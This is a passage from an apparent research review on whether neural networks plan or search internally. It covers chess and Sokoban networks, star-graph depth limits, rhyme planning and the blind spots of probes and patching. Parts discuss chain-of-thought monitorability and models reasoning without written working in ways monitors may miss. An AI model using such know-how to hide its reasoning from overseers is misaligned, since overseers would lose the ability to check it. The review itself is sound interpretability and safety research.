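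*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin et al., 2026) adds a little evidence from a newer Leela network. It broke the network's computation into simpler features and identified those that most influenced each candidate move. The sets of features for the two leading moves overlapped by only 7% on average, which suggests that the network works on the moves in parallel. But Leela's design would encourage this anyway, because the network scores each move from the activations of the squares where the move starts and ends. Separate calculations for each move also do not show that the network considers what could happen after either move.

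The evidence that Leela considers the opponent's replies is also incomplete. Cruz could read these replies from the activations to some extent, but patching their squares had no significant direct effect unless one of the player's own moves went to the same square. A chess search has to consider the opponent's possible replies, including those that would spoil the plan. Leela may take replies into account in a way that patching one square doesn't disturb. For now, the evidence supports look-ahead along one line, and perhaps two, better than it supports a search through a tree of moves and replies.

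### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues applied the logit lens after each layer of Leela to study how it overrides winning moves it has already identified. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle or late layer but not in the final output. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, and required that the network play the rest of the solution correctly once given the first move.

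The look-ahead appeared to work normally in these positions. The third move's square still had an unusually large effect, and a probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The researchers also applied the network's separate output for estimating who will win to the positions after each move. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, it rated the correct move above the one Leela had chosen.

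Of the solutions, 87% involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually replaced the winning move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. They found the direction in the activations that makes Leela give more weight to the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations the opposite way after one of the last layers. With a setting chosen on other puzzles, this recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

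The intervention also affected puzzles it was not aimed at. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 more with the intervention but failed 129 it had previously solved. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, which should not have happened if the intervention only stopped Leela from rejecting moves it had already found. Less caution seems to help with puzzles in general, partly because their solutions are so often sacrifices. The explanation is still plausible for many forgotten puzzles, but the 71.7% figure probably overstates how many Leela failed because of this preference alone.

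The training objective favors the correct moves in the forgotten puzzles, so it isn't why the network fails to play them. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates Leela's training data on these puzzles, and on average it gave 93% of its visits to the correct move. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the solutions. They probably never did, so the network kept to the cautious play that works well in ordinary games.

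Forgotten puzzles complicate the search for mesa-optimizers. A network can work out a good plan and then act on a heuristic instead, so finding the plan in its activations does not show that the plan controls its behavior. A network that gives a wrong answer may also have found the right one internally, which is another reason to be cautious about interpreting drops in accuracy after training removes the traces.

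### Optimization while learning from examples

Other researchers use the word "mesa-optimizer" for transformers that learn from the examples in their input. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to predict the next item in artificial sequences. In the simplest kind, a fixed rule turns each item into the next, but the rule differs between sequences, so the network has to infer it from the items so far.

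Their theory is that the network does this by gradient descent, the method that trained the network itself. Take the sequence 1, 2, 4, where each number is some multiple of the one before. For a guess Φ at the multiplier, half the sum of the squared errors is

L(Φ) = ½[(2 − Φ)² + (4 − 2Φ)²].

Its slope is 5Φ − 10. The guess starts at Φ = 0 and moves against the slope by a tenth of the slope's value each time, going to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. The prediction for the next number goes from 4 to 6 to 7, approaching the correct answer of 8. This all happens in the activations, and the network's weights stay the same.

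The researchers proved that one layer of a simplified transformer can carry out one such step. When they trained a single layer of this kind, its weights almost exactly matched those in the proof. In standard transformers with three and seven attention layers, prediction error fell with sequence length in nearly the same way as it did for three and seven steps of the proposed algorithm. The evidence for these larger networks is less direct, because it comes mainly from similar error curves and from probes.

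These networks fit part of the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer better than the Sokoban network does, because researchers can write down the objective the networks minimize. But the algorithm improves one guess step by step instead of choosing among candidates, and it has no actions to select or future states to bring about. It optimizes a description of the data it has already received, and a better description helps it predict the next item, which is what the training rewarded. The finding makes it more plausible that transformers can learn optimization procedures in general, but it has little bearing on whether they plan towards goals of their own.

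### What the cases have in common

The Sokoban network is about a twelfth the size of the 15-million-parameter Dualformer that solved mazes, so size alone doesn't explain why researchers have failed to find search elsewhere. Its advantage is that it can refine the same plan over many moves, whereas a Dualformer that answers directly has to choose the first step of its route in one forward pass.

Recurrence probably also made the search easier to learn. The network uses the same weights at every square and on every pass, so once training has found a kernel that extends a path by one square, the network can apply it at any square and on any pass. An ordinary transformer would have to learn that operation again in each layer. In Hubinger and colleagues' formula, reuse lowers f(x), the amount of optimization needed to build a search. Reuse may also help with reachability, because extending a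 path by only a square or two can already improve the next push, before training has found the rest of the algorithm.

Some of this doesn't require recurrence. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) also found a plan that influenced the moves of a Sokoban network without recurrence, although they did not work out how the network builds the plan. Leela's network isn't recurrent either. Both networks show evidence of plans or look-ahead, but the case for search is weaker than in the recurrent network.

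The two games also suit search unusually well. Both are played on a board, and the networks keep separate activations for each square, so there is an obvious place for a plan to form and for researchers to look for it. The rules never change, success is easy to score, and training supplied hundreds of thousands of puzzles or vast numbers of positions. The formula predicts that search should be advantageous when a single method works across so many situations. Language models work on a much wider range of tasks, most of which have no board on which to lay out a plan.

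Researchers also picked these networks because they already seemed likely to plan. The Sokoban design had performed better with extra thinking time since its introduction in 2019, and Leela was the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. The two successes show that training can produce internal planning, but we can't infer from such promising candidates how often it does.

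## Do larger models search more deeply without writing it down?

The Sokoban and Leela networks are much smaller than current language models. If researchers have failed to find search elsewhere because the networks were too small, larger models should be able to plan further ahead in a single forward pass. Path-finding puzzles can test this, because an experimenter can remove the clues that a heuristic would use and set how many steps ahead a network has to look.

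### Star graphs

A star graph has several branches of equal length leading out from a central point. In the puzzle, the centre is the start and the target is the end of one branch. The network has to name the first point after the centre on the path to the target. In this example, the start is 7 and the target is 8.

```
     .-- 4 -- 9 -- 2
     |
7 ---+-- 1 -- 5 -- 8
     |
     '-- 3 -- 6 -- 0
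```

Instead of a picture, the network receives a list of links in random order: 5–8, 7–3, 9–2, 7–1, 6–0, 4–9, 1–5, 3–6, 7–4. The start, 7, links to 1, 3 and 4, and each of these has one link back to the start and one link onward. The right answer is 1, but only because it leads to 5, which leads to the target, 8. A network can beat guessing only by connecting the start to the target through the points in between, so choosing the first point takes look-ahead. Each puzzle has its own random numbering, so memorizing old puzzles doesn't help.

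*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses these puzzles to measure how many steps a model can plan without writing anything. The example counts as three steps, one for each link between start and target. The paper leaves out two-step puzzles, where the answer is the point listed next to the target.

They tested puzzles with two, three, four, five and ten branches. Guessing is right half the time with two branches but only a tenth of the time with ten, so they converted accuracy into a score they call skill. With k branches,

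skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

Guessing scores 0 and a perfect record scores 1. A model that answers 60% correctly with three branches scores 0.4. Xu and colleagues credited a model with planning at a given depth if, for at least one number of branches, it beat guessing by a margin that guessing would reach about once in 100,000 tests.

### How deep each model got

They trained a small transformer from scratch and fine-tuned several existing language models, always using puzzles of a single depth and training only on the answers. They could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, so they put three solved examples in its prompt and switched off its written reasoning.

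| Model | Examples at each depth | Most steps planned |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | 100,000 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3, in the prompt | 7 |

The small transformer solved every three-step puzzle with up to five branches, but on four-step puzzles it did no better than guessing. Increasing its layers from eight to 16 or 32 made no difference, and neither did making it wider. The larger Qwen 3, which has 20,000 times as many parameters, reached only two steps further.

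Size helped much more with the number of branches than with depth. With ten branches, the small transformer never even learned to name a point next to the start, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen solved every three-step puzzle. The total number of points doesn't explain the limit on depth, because GPT-4o solved three-step puzzles with 31 points but failed on six-step puzzles with 13.

Xu and colleagues conclude that increasing model size does little to increase search depth. Their table gives some reason to think they understate the effect, because the larger models were trained on far fewer examples, GPT-4o on only 100. They accept that more data might raise the depth limit, but doubt it because performance falls so abruptly from one depth to the next.

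The results at the limit are also uneven. At five steps, the larger Qwen 3 solved puzzles with four or five branches but not with two or three. GPT-4o solved them with every number of branches except four. Two branches should not be harder than four, so some of these failures probably come from an unlucky training run rather than a lack of ability.

The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 depends on whether the prompt included examples. Without examples, GPT-4o managed four steps and GPT-5.4 managed five, a gain that Xu and colleagues emphasize is small. With three examples and no training, GPT-4o still managed four steps, but GPT-5.4 managed seven. In that setting, average skill at five steps was 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.82 for GPT-5.4. Even without examples, GPT-5.4 beat guessing at six steps for all five numbers of branches, with a skill of 0.10 to 0.23, though it missed the strict threshold each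 time. Five such results are very unlikely to be luck. The newer model clearly plans further, though its training may differ as much as its size.

### Finding a procedure and carrying it out

Models trained directly on six-, seven- or eight-step puzzles never beat guessing. But the larger Qwen 3, trained only on five-step puzzles, beat guessing on puzzles of up to eight steps. It could therefore carry out an eight-step procedure, even though it could not learn one by training on eight-step puzzles.

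This is the reachability problem in an extreme form. A network that follows three of the eight links scores no better than one that follows none, so training gets no signal until the whole chain works. The small transformer's learning curves fit this account. The model first learned to name any point next to the start, which is no better than guessing. Then its accuracy either jumped to nearly 100% or stayed where it was while the network memorized its training puzzles.

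The mistakes show what the models had learned. When the 7-billion-parameter Qwen was given puzzles deeper than those it had trained on, 95% of its wrong answers were points further along the correct branch. In the example above, this would mean answering 5 instead of 1. We would expect this error from a model that traces the links back from the target towards the start and runs out of steps.

The difficulty disappeared when Xu and colleagues trained the models to write out the path backwards from the target, which in the example is 8, 5, 1. The large models then solved even 20-step puzzles after about 20 updates to their weights.

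The researchers next used Deng and colleagues' stepwise removal to train the small transformer to solve puzzles without writing out the path. On puzzles with two branches, it could then solve up to six steps in a single forward pass, up from three after training on answers alone. On puzzles with three or more branches, it could still solve only three steps.

For two branches, this supports the assumption behind the inference from trained search, although Liang and Pan's arithmetic networks were a counterexample to that assumption. In this case, training on written steps produced a procedure that answer-only training never found. The absence of deep planning in an answer-only network is therefore weak evidence about what a network trained on written steps might contain.

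Xu and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to the small network's limited capacity. But at seven steps with two branches, its skill was −1, meaning it got every puzzle wrong. A network that simply couldn't search far enough ahead should still have picked one of the two points next to the start and been right half the time. Training seems to have broken down instead, as it did in one of Deng and colleagues' multiplication runs.

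The procedure these models learned is also not quite a search, because only one path leads from the target back to the start, and a network that traces it backwards never has to compare branches. The small transformer appears to trace this path when there are more than two branches. In puzzles with four or five, its early layers draw information from the target and its later layers from points progressively closer to the start. The depth limits therefore measure how far a model can look ahead along a single path. A model could be good at this and bad at comparing plans, or the reverse.

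### What changes when the puzzles vary in depth

A much smaller gap in difficulty between puzzles can make deep look-ahead learnable. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained a six-layer transformer on graphs of up to 41 points, with one-way links that could branch and rejoin. They gave it answers but no written steps. They defined look-ahead as the number of steps the network must explore before it can tell which neighbour of the start leads to the goal. The results depended heavily on the mix of training puzzles.

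| Training puzzles | Accuracy at 4 steps | 5 steps | 14 steps | 16 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random graphs, mostly 1 or 2 steps | 93% | 26% | 51% | 50% | 49% |
| Equal shares of 1 to 12 steps | 100% | 100% | 96% | 67% | 49% |
| Equal shares of 1 to 20 steps | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 97% |

A six-layer network planned 20 steps ahead, while the 32-layer version of Xu and colleagues' transformer failed at four steps. Saparov and colleagues also trained a network on star graphs of mixed sizes, and it solved almost every new graph.

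Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the mix of depths. Each extra step repeats the same operation, so a network that has learned to look two steps ahead has already learned most of what it needs to look three steps ahead. This is plausible, but the two experiments also differ in other ways. Saparov and colleagues used 883 million training puzzles, while the small transformer was trained on 100,000, though it went through them hundreds of times. Saparov and colleagues also let each position draw on the whole list of links, whereas a standard language model, like those Xu and colleagues tested, can draw only on earlier positions. Neither group varied these conditions one at a time.

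Saparov and colleagues examined how their network found its answers by altering its attention one connection at a time, then using activation patching to work out what each important connection carried. They found that the network stores a set of reachable points for each point in the graph, and that each layer merges overlapping sets.

On the star graph above, with links pointing outwards, point 1 begins with the set {1, 5} and point 5 with {5, 8}. After one merge, point 1 has {1, 5, 8}. The target, 8, is now in point 1's set but not in the sets of points 3 and 4, so the network chooses 1. Each merge can double the distance covered.

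The researchers identified this procedure in 92% to 99% of the puzzles they checked at each depth from one to 19 steps, compared with at most 5% for an untrained network. The procedure also explains why the network trained on up to 12 steps failed at 16. Only about three quarters of its merges joined the largest sets available, because its training had not required it to reach further.

This comes closer to internal search than tracing backwards does. The network computes what lies beyond each neighbour and picks the one that leads to the goal. But it only checks whether a route reaches the goal, and doesn't rank the routes that do. Like the Sokoban network, it learned without search traces, but it has no recurrence and its training rewarded only the correct next point.

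Saparov and colleagues trained networks with 0.9 million to 60.4 million parameters on graphs of up to 31 points and found no relation between a network's size and the number of examples it needed to learn the search procedure. When they kept the network the same and made the graphs larger, the share of training runs that succeeded fell towards zero. They conclude that scale alone won't produce robust search, but allow that much larger models might be different.

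Ordinary training data probably fall between the data used in these experiments. Text contains problems of many depths, which should help, but easy ones are surely far more common. The random graphs used to train the network also included some deep puzzles, but too few for it to learn from. By this reasoning, a capable model is most likely to have learned deep look-ahead where its training data included many problems of gradually increasing difficulty, such as mathematics and programming exercises.

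### Room for more than training finds

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) constructs a transformer with k layers that can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead before each move, which is nine steps with six layers and 33 with eight. Like Saparov and colleagues' network, it roughly doubles its range with each additional layer and lets every position draw on the whole input, so the numbers don't transfer exactly to Xu and colleagues' eight-layer transformer. Still, 33 steps is far more than the three that transformer managed, and adding layers didn't narrow the gap, so having too few layers is a poor explanation for its failure.

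Ma and Sojoudi chose the weights for this construction themselves. Their proof that training finds a search covers only a simpler case, a two-layer network trained on written traces of depth-first search. They fixed the first layer and trained part of the second. One component of the second layer favours unvisited neighbours, and another more weakly favours returning to the previous point, so the network backs up only when it has no unvisited neighbour to move to. Training on every renumbering of one simple graph was enough for this rule to work on any graph with the same number of points.

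The network identifies the points it has already visited by reading its own trace. If training removed the trace, the rule would lose the record it depends on, and the network would need a different mechanism to search internally. A network can therefore learn to write out a real search, including dead ends, without learning a search that could run in a single forward pass. Backward tracing on star graphs survives the removal of the trace more easily because it doesn't need a record of abandoned options.

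### Planning for a later word

Language models often have to prepare for a word before they write it. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the choice of "an" depends on the next word, "accountant". In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), Hanna and Ameisen used such sentences to test Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

They say a model plans only if its representation of a later word both causes the model to write that word, which they call forward planning, and shapes the words leading up to it, which they call backward planning. Being able to read the later word from the activations is not enough.

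The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. The two smallest models always chose "a", and those in between improved steadily with size. In a similar test, the smaller models could calculate that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so failing to work out the later word doesn't fully explain their errors.

To see how the models chose, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's computation into features, each responding to roughly one concept. In the largest model, a feature for "accountant" was active before the article and strengthened other features that favour "an". Switching off such features made the model less likely to choose "an". Making them five times stronger often corrected models that had chosen wrongly, including the 4- and 8-billion-parameter ones. When the researchers blocked the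 route through intermediate features, the effect became much weaker, so a simple association between "accountant" and "an" doesn't explain most of it.

This look-ahead grows with scale, but it reaches only one word past the choice. Rhyming couplets allow longer plans. Hanna and Ameisen summarize an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line about a carrot that ended in "grab it". The model's second line ended in "a starving rabbit". When the researchers changed a feature for "rabbit" that controlled the rhyme, the words leading up to the rhyme changed to suit the new ending.

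The Qwen models mostly used a simpler rule. They showed little sign of a plan at the start of the second line. Near its end, they retrieved the sound from the end of the first line and produced a word to match. This rule is enough to make a rhyme, and the largest model produced an exact one about 60% of the time.

Hanna and Ameisen tested for longer plans by weakening the features for a couplet's rhyme and strengthening the features for a different rhyme. The 14-billion-parameter model then switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. Earlier words in the line also changed, but they led up to the new rhyme no better than the original words had. This suggests that the model plans the rhyme in advance (forward planning) but hardly adjusts the earlier words to prepare for it (backward planning).

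The researchers did find a few cases where the larger models prepared a short phrase. One feature favoured the word "night" before the model had written "in the". When the researchers strengthened features like this while the models wrote children's stories, the models sometimes built a suitable phrase around the word, and larger models did so more often. The effect depended on how strongly the researchers intervened, and only a minority of couplets contained such features.

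The contrast between Haiku and Qwen fits the idea that longer planning appears with scale, since Hanna and Ameisen describe Claude as vastly larger than the open models in such studies. But this is only one comparison, and the models come from different families.

Hanna and Ameisen also suggest why planning might come late. During ordinary training on text, a model predicts each word with the correct earlier words in front of it. If it wrongly predicts "a", the training text supplies "an" anyway, and it can still predict "accountant" correctly, so the mistake affects only one prediction. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own output and has to continue from the words it has already chosen, which may favor planning more strongly. If so, results from models trained mainly to predict text could underestimate planning in models that went through long reinforcement learning.

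The Qwen experiments provide evidence about how far ahead a model prepares, but only indirect evidence about whether it searches. None of them tested whether the models compare several possible words or endings.

### A model that changes its answer before giving it

Cui and Ye's study of a latent reasoning model does involve several candidates. The model, Huginn, has 3.5 billion parameters and passes its activations through the same four layers repeatedly before it answers. Cui and Ye used 30 repetitions, which, with two layers before and two after, makes 124 layers of sequential computation for each answer.

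Huginn was trained with varying numbers of repetitions, so its output stage can turn the activations after any repetition into a proper answer. This let Cui and Ye see which answer it would have given after each one. They used 260 multiple-choice questions with four options and presented each in 25 different orders.

On a question about how starfish are classified, Huginn first spread its probability across the options, then favoured "fish", and finally switched to "echinoderm". Cui and Ye counted a switch as backtracking if one answer led for at least three repetitions and another then led for at least three and became the final answer. Backtracking occurred in 32% of cases. The abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question 72% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

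The model also took longer to settle when the choice was harder. Plausible wrong options made the initial phase 54% longer than obviously wrong ones did. (The study's abstract says implausible options made it 54% shorter, but the figure in the body corresponds to a reduction of about 35%.) When none of the options was correct, the probabilities never settled on any of them.

Cui and Ye describe this as a search that the model developed by itself. Their results do show candidates competing over time, which the star-graph experiments don't. But the questions supplied the candidates, so Huginn didn't have to generate any. The switch could also have a simpler cause. Huginn might quickly favour "fish" by association with the word "starfish", but need more repetitions to recall the correct classification. The leading answer would then change without the model evaluating "fish" and rejecting it.

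The accuracy figures don't settle this. Cui and Ye report 34% higher accuracy in cases with backtracking, which they attribute to the revision, but only 52% of switches ended on the correct answer. If the 34% is a relative gain, the model was right in only about 39% of the other cases. The questions on which it switched may also have differed from the rest. Cui and Ye did not edit the activations, so they could not check whether the early lead of "fish" affected the later choice of "echinoderm".

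Architecture matters more than size here. Huginn is smaller than most of the language models that Xu and colleagues tested, but like the Sokoban network, it can apply the same operation many times before answering.

### Harder problems without written working

Star graphs and rhymes are narrow tests, and newer models are much more capable than GPT-5.4. Broader measurements show that models are getting better at reasoning without written steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that this reasoning improves with some changes to the architecture and when the base model, which has only been trained to predict text, has lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so a model with a perplexity of ten is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

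The post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence that the two measures improve together. It also notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which reuses its layers as Huginn does.

According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. The hardest problems that earlier models had solved this way would take the student about six minutes.

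This makes it hard to argue that capable models can do only a few steps of reasoning in their activations. Seven steps on a star graph was the best result for a model from March 2026 that could not be trained on the task, and it should not be treated as a limit for later models. If Astra really is looped, however, the improvement may come more from repeated layers than from size, and it would then be weak evidence of what an ordinary transformer gains from being larger.

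It is harder to tell whether the improvement involves search, because the estimated time describes how a student would work. A student might spend most of 40 minutes on approaches that fail, while a model that recognizes the right approach at once can skip them. For example, if a problem asks for the last digit of 7 to the power 2026, someone who has never seen such a question might try several methods before noticing that the last digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the order 7, 9, 3, 1. A model that has already learned this pattern only has to divide 2026 by 4, note the remainder of 2 and answer 9. This is another example of amortization, because the exploration happened during training.

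A model with lower perplexity predicts text better, usually because it has learned more facts and patterns, and recognizing these lets it solve problems in fewer steps. We would therefore expect a link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning whether models were learning better heuristics or learning to search.

Recognition is probably only part of the explanation. A difficult competition problem usually combines several ideas, and a model that answers it directly must still carry intermediate results from one to the next, which is evidence of longer internal calculation. But the multiplication and parity networks calculated exact answers internally without choosing between alternatives, and a model could solve a hard problem the same way once it had recognized the method.

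A better test would vary the length of the solution separately from the number of approaches worth comparing. Path-finding puzzles could do this if each link had a numerical weight and several routes reached the target. The model could not solve them just by tracing back from the target, because it would have to add up the weights on each route and choose the one with the lowest total. If newer models could solve such puzzles directly, with many routes and unfamiliar weights, they would probably be comparing plans internally. Higher scores on long problems with only one approach worth considering would not show this.

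## Could search be present and the tools miss it?

Puzzles with weighted routes could show that a model behaves as though it compares plans. To confirm that it does compare them, researchers would have to find the comparison in the model's activations, which they have rarely managed outside board games and small graph puzzles. These failures are stronger evidence against search if the tools would usually detect a search that was there.

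### What a failed probe shows

To train a probe, researchers choose a quantity, a layer, a position and usually a simple readout, such as a weighted sum of the activations. If the probe does no better than guessing, the quantity is probably not available there in that form. To conclude that the network does not search, they must also assume that any search would have left the quantity there.

The maze with corridors of nine and fourteen squares shows how this assumption can fail. A network could choose the shorter route without storing either length, by extending both routes one square at a time and taking whichever reaches the exit first. A researcher who expected the network to compare the lengths might then probe for them and find neither. The Sokoban network chooses between routes in much this way, which may be why Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 probe for the value of each plan failed.

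### The wrong quantity or the wrong place

A probe for the wrong quantity can fail even when the network solves the task exactly. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to track objects through a series of rearrangements, as in a game with shuffled cups.

| Move | Cups that swap | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First and second | B, A, C |
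| 2 | Second and third | B, C, A |
| 3 | First and second | C, B, A |
| 4 | Second and third | C, A, B |

Li and colleagues found that their models combined neighbouring moves, and found no evidence that they worked out these orders one after another. Moves 1 and 2 together send the first cup to the end of the row, and so do moves 3 and 4, so the network only has to make that change twice. In the idealized version of this algorithm, the activations at the last position represent move 4 alone, then moves 3 and 4 combined, then the final order. They never represent C, B, A, the order after three moves, so a probe for that order at that position would fail even though the network tracks the cups perfectly.

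Which token a researcher examines can also matter a great deal. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) had language models write out solutions to grade-school word problems. They then copied the activations at one token of the solution into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. With Qwen 2.5 7B, copying from a verb produced the right answer 47% of the time, compared with 12% for a number used in a calculation. A researcher who looked only at number tokens, a natural place to look for arithmetic, would have missed most of the effect.

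After a patch from a verb, however, the models more often wrote out a chain of reasoning before answering. The patch may have prompted them to reason in steps, so the verbs may not contain the solution.

A search may also be spread across several places. In Saparov and colleagues' network, each point in the graph has its own set of reachable points, so a probe at any one position would find only a fragment of the search.

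### Unfamiliar ways of storing information

Most probes assume that a network stores each item along its own direction in the activations, so that a weighted sum can read it. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes small networks that do not store items this way. The researchers trained recurrent networks to read up to nine symbols and repeat them. For each place in the sequence, they looked for directions that held its symbol, then swapped the contents of those directions between two runs. If they had found the right directions, the network would output a predictable mixture of the two sequences.

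| Numbers in the network's memory | Sequences repeated correctly | Swaps that worked, using directions | Swaps that worked, using scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 87% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 91% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The smallest networks repeated almost every sequence, but the swaps along directions never worked on them. These networks had stored the symbols at different scales, much as the number 3.72 stores three digits. A weighted sum can't extract the 7, because the middle digit climbs from 0 to 9 and then starts again each time the first digit rises by one. Swaps that accounted for scale usually worked.

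Csordás and colleagues also checked whether their original method could work in networks this small. The method worked on a control network of the same size that repeated sequences without receiving its own previous output as input. The failed swaps were therefore good evidence about how the smallest networks stored the symbols, but no evidence that the networks had lost them.

The researchers knew that the symbols had to be stored somewhere in the networks, because the networks could reproduce them. Solving a maze wouldn't give the same assurance that a network searches, since it could reach the right answer without searching. The result also raises a problem for experiments on trained search, because most of them use small networks, which were the hardest to interpret when memory was tight.

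A network can also hold several candidates in the same activations. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a two-layer transformer with latent steps can search a graph this way. In their construction, every point in the graph has its own direction, and the activations at each latent step are the sum of the directions for all the points reached so far, scaled to a fixed length. The activations' match with each point therefore weakens as the search widens, from 1/√4 = 0.5 when it has reached four points to 1/√25 = 0.2 when it has reached 25. A probe trained to identify one current point would not show that there were several.

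Zhu and colleagues then trained a two-layer network on ProsQA, the logic puzzles about daxes and wugs. Its latent steps matched reachable points more strongly than unreachable ones, and points at the edge of the search more strongly than those behind it. Points on the correct path scored highest. A researcher who recorded only the top-scoring point at each step would have seen a single correct line of reasoning and none of the alternatives. This is good evidence that a probe could miss the alternatives. The evidence that the network compares them is weaker, because Zhu and colleagues did not edit the activations, and Aswal and colleagues later found similar patterns in a network that could not feed its activations back.

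Finally, a network may work with abstractions that the researcher has not thought of. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to write out shortest paths in graphs of up to ten points. The network learned a kind of map of the graph's links, on which links a few steps apart lie close together. Distances on this map had a correlation of 0.92 with those from spectral decomposition, a graph theory technique. The researchers found no evidence that the network used the standard methods, which build up the shortest distances from point to point.

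The network appears to choose its next point by comparing the links at its current point with those at the target and following whichever is closest. In the star graph that starts at 7 and ends at 8, it would compare 7–4, 7–1 and 7–3 with 5–8 and choose 7–1. A probe for the distances that a standard method stores could easily have found nothing.

Whether this counts as search is debatable. The network compares candidate steps and selects the best, which fits a minimal definition. But it never works out where each step leads, because the map it computes already provides an estimate. It therefore falls near the middle of the continuum between search and heuristics that Ivanitskiy and colleagues described.

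### Information that the network does not use

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and find a plan where there isn't one. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict numbers well ahead of the current one, even though the model only has to add two each time and needs no plan.

Hanna and Ameisen also tested an earlier claim that successful probes show planning. Language models read the first sentence of a children's story and added a sentence that introduced an animal. Before Llama-3 8B had written anything, a probe could predict which of four common animals it would choose, with a score of 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But when Hanna and Ameisen replaced all the activations at the last token of the prompt with those from a story that led to a different animal, the new animal appeared less than 10% of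 the time in every model they tested, and most of the stories kept their original animal.

The probe may have picked up on the setting of the story, which makes some animals more likely than others. Hanna and Ameisen also note that the words before the animal, such as "a small, curious", would suit many animals, so the models did not need to choose one in advance. But the patch could have missed a real plan spread over several positions, because the models could still draw on the rest of the prompt.

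Even random networks can seem to contain meaningful features. Researchers often use an auxiliary network, such as a transcoder, to pick out features, then automatically score how well a short description fits each one. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that these scores did not distinguish a trained language model with 410 million parameters from one with random weights. A random network is therefore a useful control, and Jenner and colleagues used one when probing Leela.

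Trying many interventions creates another risk of false positives. Mehrafarin and colleagues found at least one patch that led LLaMA 3.1 8B to the right answer for 99.5% of the word problems, although the model solved only 8.7% when it had to answer directly. But they tried every token of the written solution at about half of the layers, which can mean thousands of attempts per problem. If each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of succeeding by luck, at least one of 2,000 attempts would succeed about 98% of the time. They did test whether the patches' content mattered by replacing the activations in successful patches with random numbers of the same overall size, and only about a fifth still worked.

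### Plans that are readable but not in use

Experiments with rhyming couplets most clearly separate readable plans from active ones. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested 14 language models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. A typical first line was "She felt a sudden sense of fright". By the line break, a model that plans ahead might already be preparing to end the next line with "night".

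They first trained probes to predict the word that would end the second line. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break did better than one at the first word of the second line, although the line break is further from the rhyme. As a control, they trained similar probes on ordinary text. Those probes did no better than a guess based on word frequencies when predicting eight tokens ahead, which is about the average distance from the line break to the rhyme.

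Next they tested whether the models used this information. They ran the same prompt with "fear" in place of "fright", copied activations from that run into the original run, and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". The table combines five such prompt pairs and shows the effect of copying activations at every layer for one position.

| Model | New rhyme after patching the rhyme word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
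|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only the largest Gemma model relied on information it had stored at the line break. The others still relied on the rhyme word, even where a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break. Using only probes, Ma and Rui might have concluded that several models had a plan at that position. They would have missed the only model that used the stored information if they had tested no Gemma model above 12 billion parameters. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Llama 3.1 70B is much larger and shows no such effect.

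Even in Gemma, this does not yet meet Hanna and Ameisen's definition of a plan. Ma and Rui measured whether the last word rhymed, not whether the earlier words led up to it, so the activations at the line break may encode only the sound to rhyme with. They also concede that these activations may influence the model only when someone inserts them artificially.

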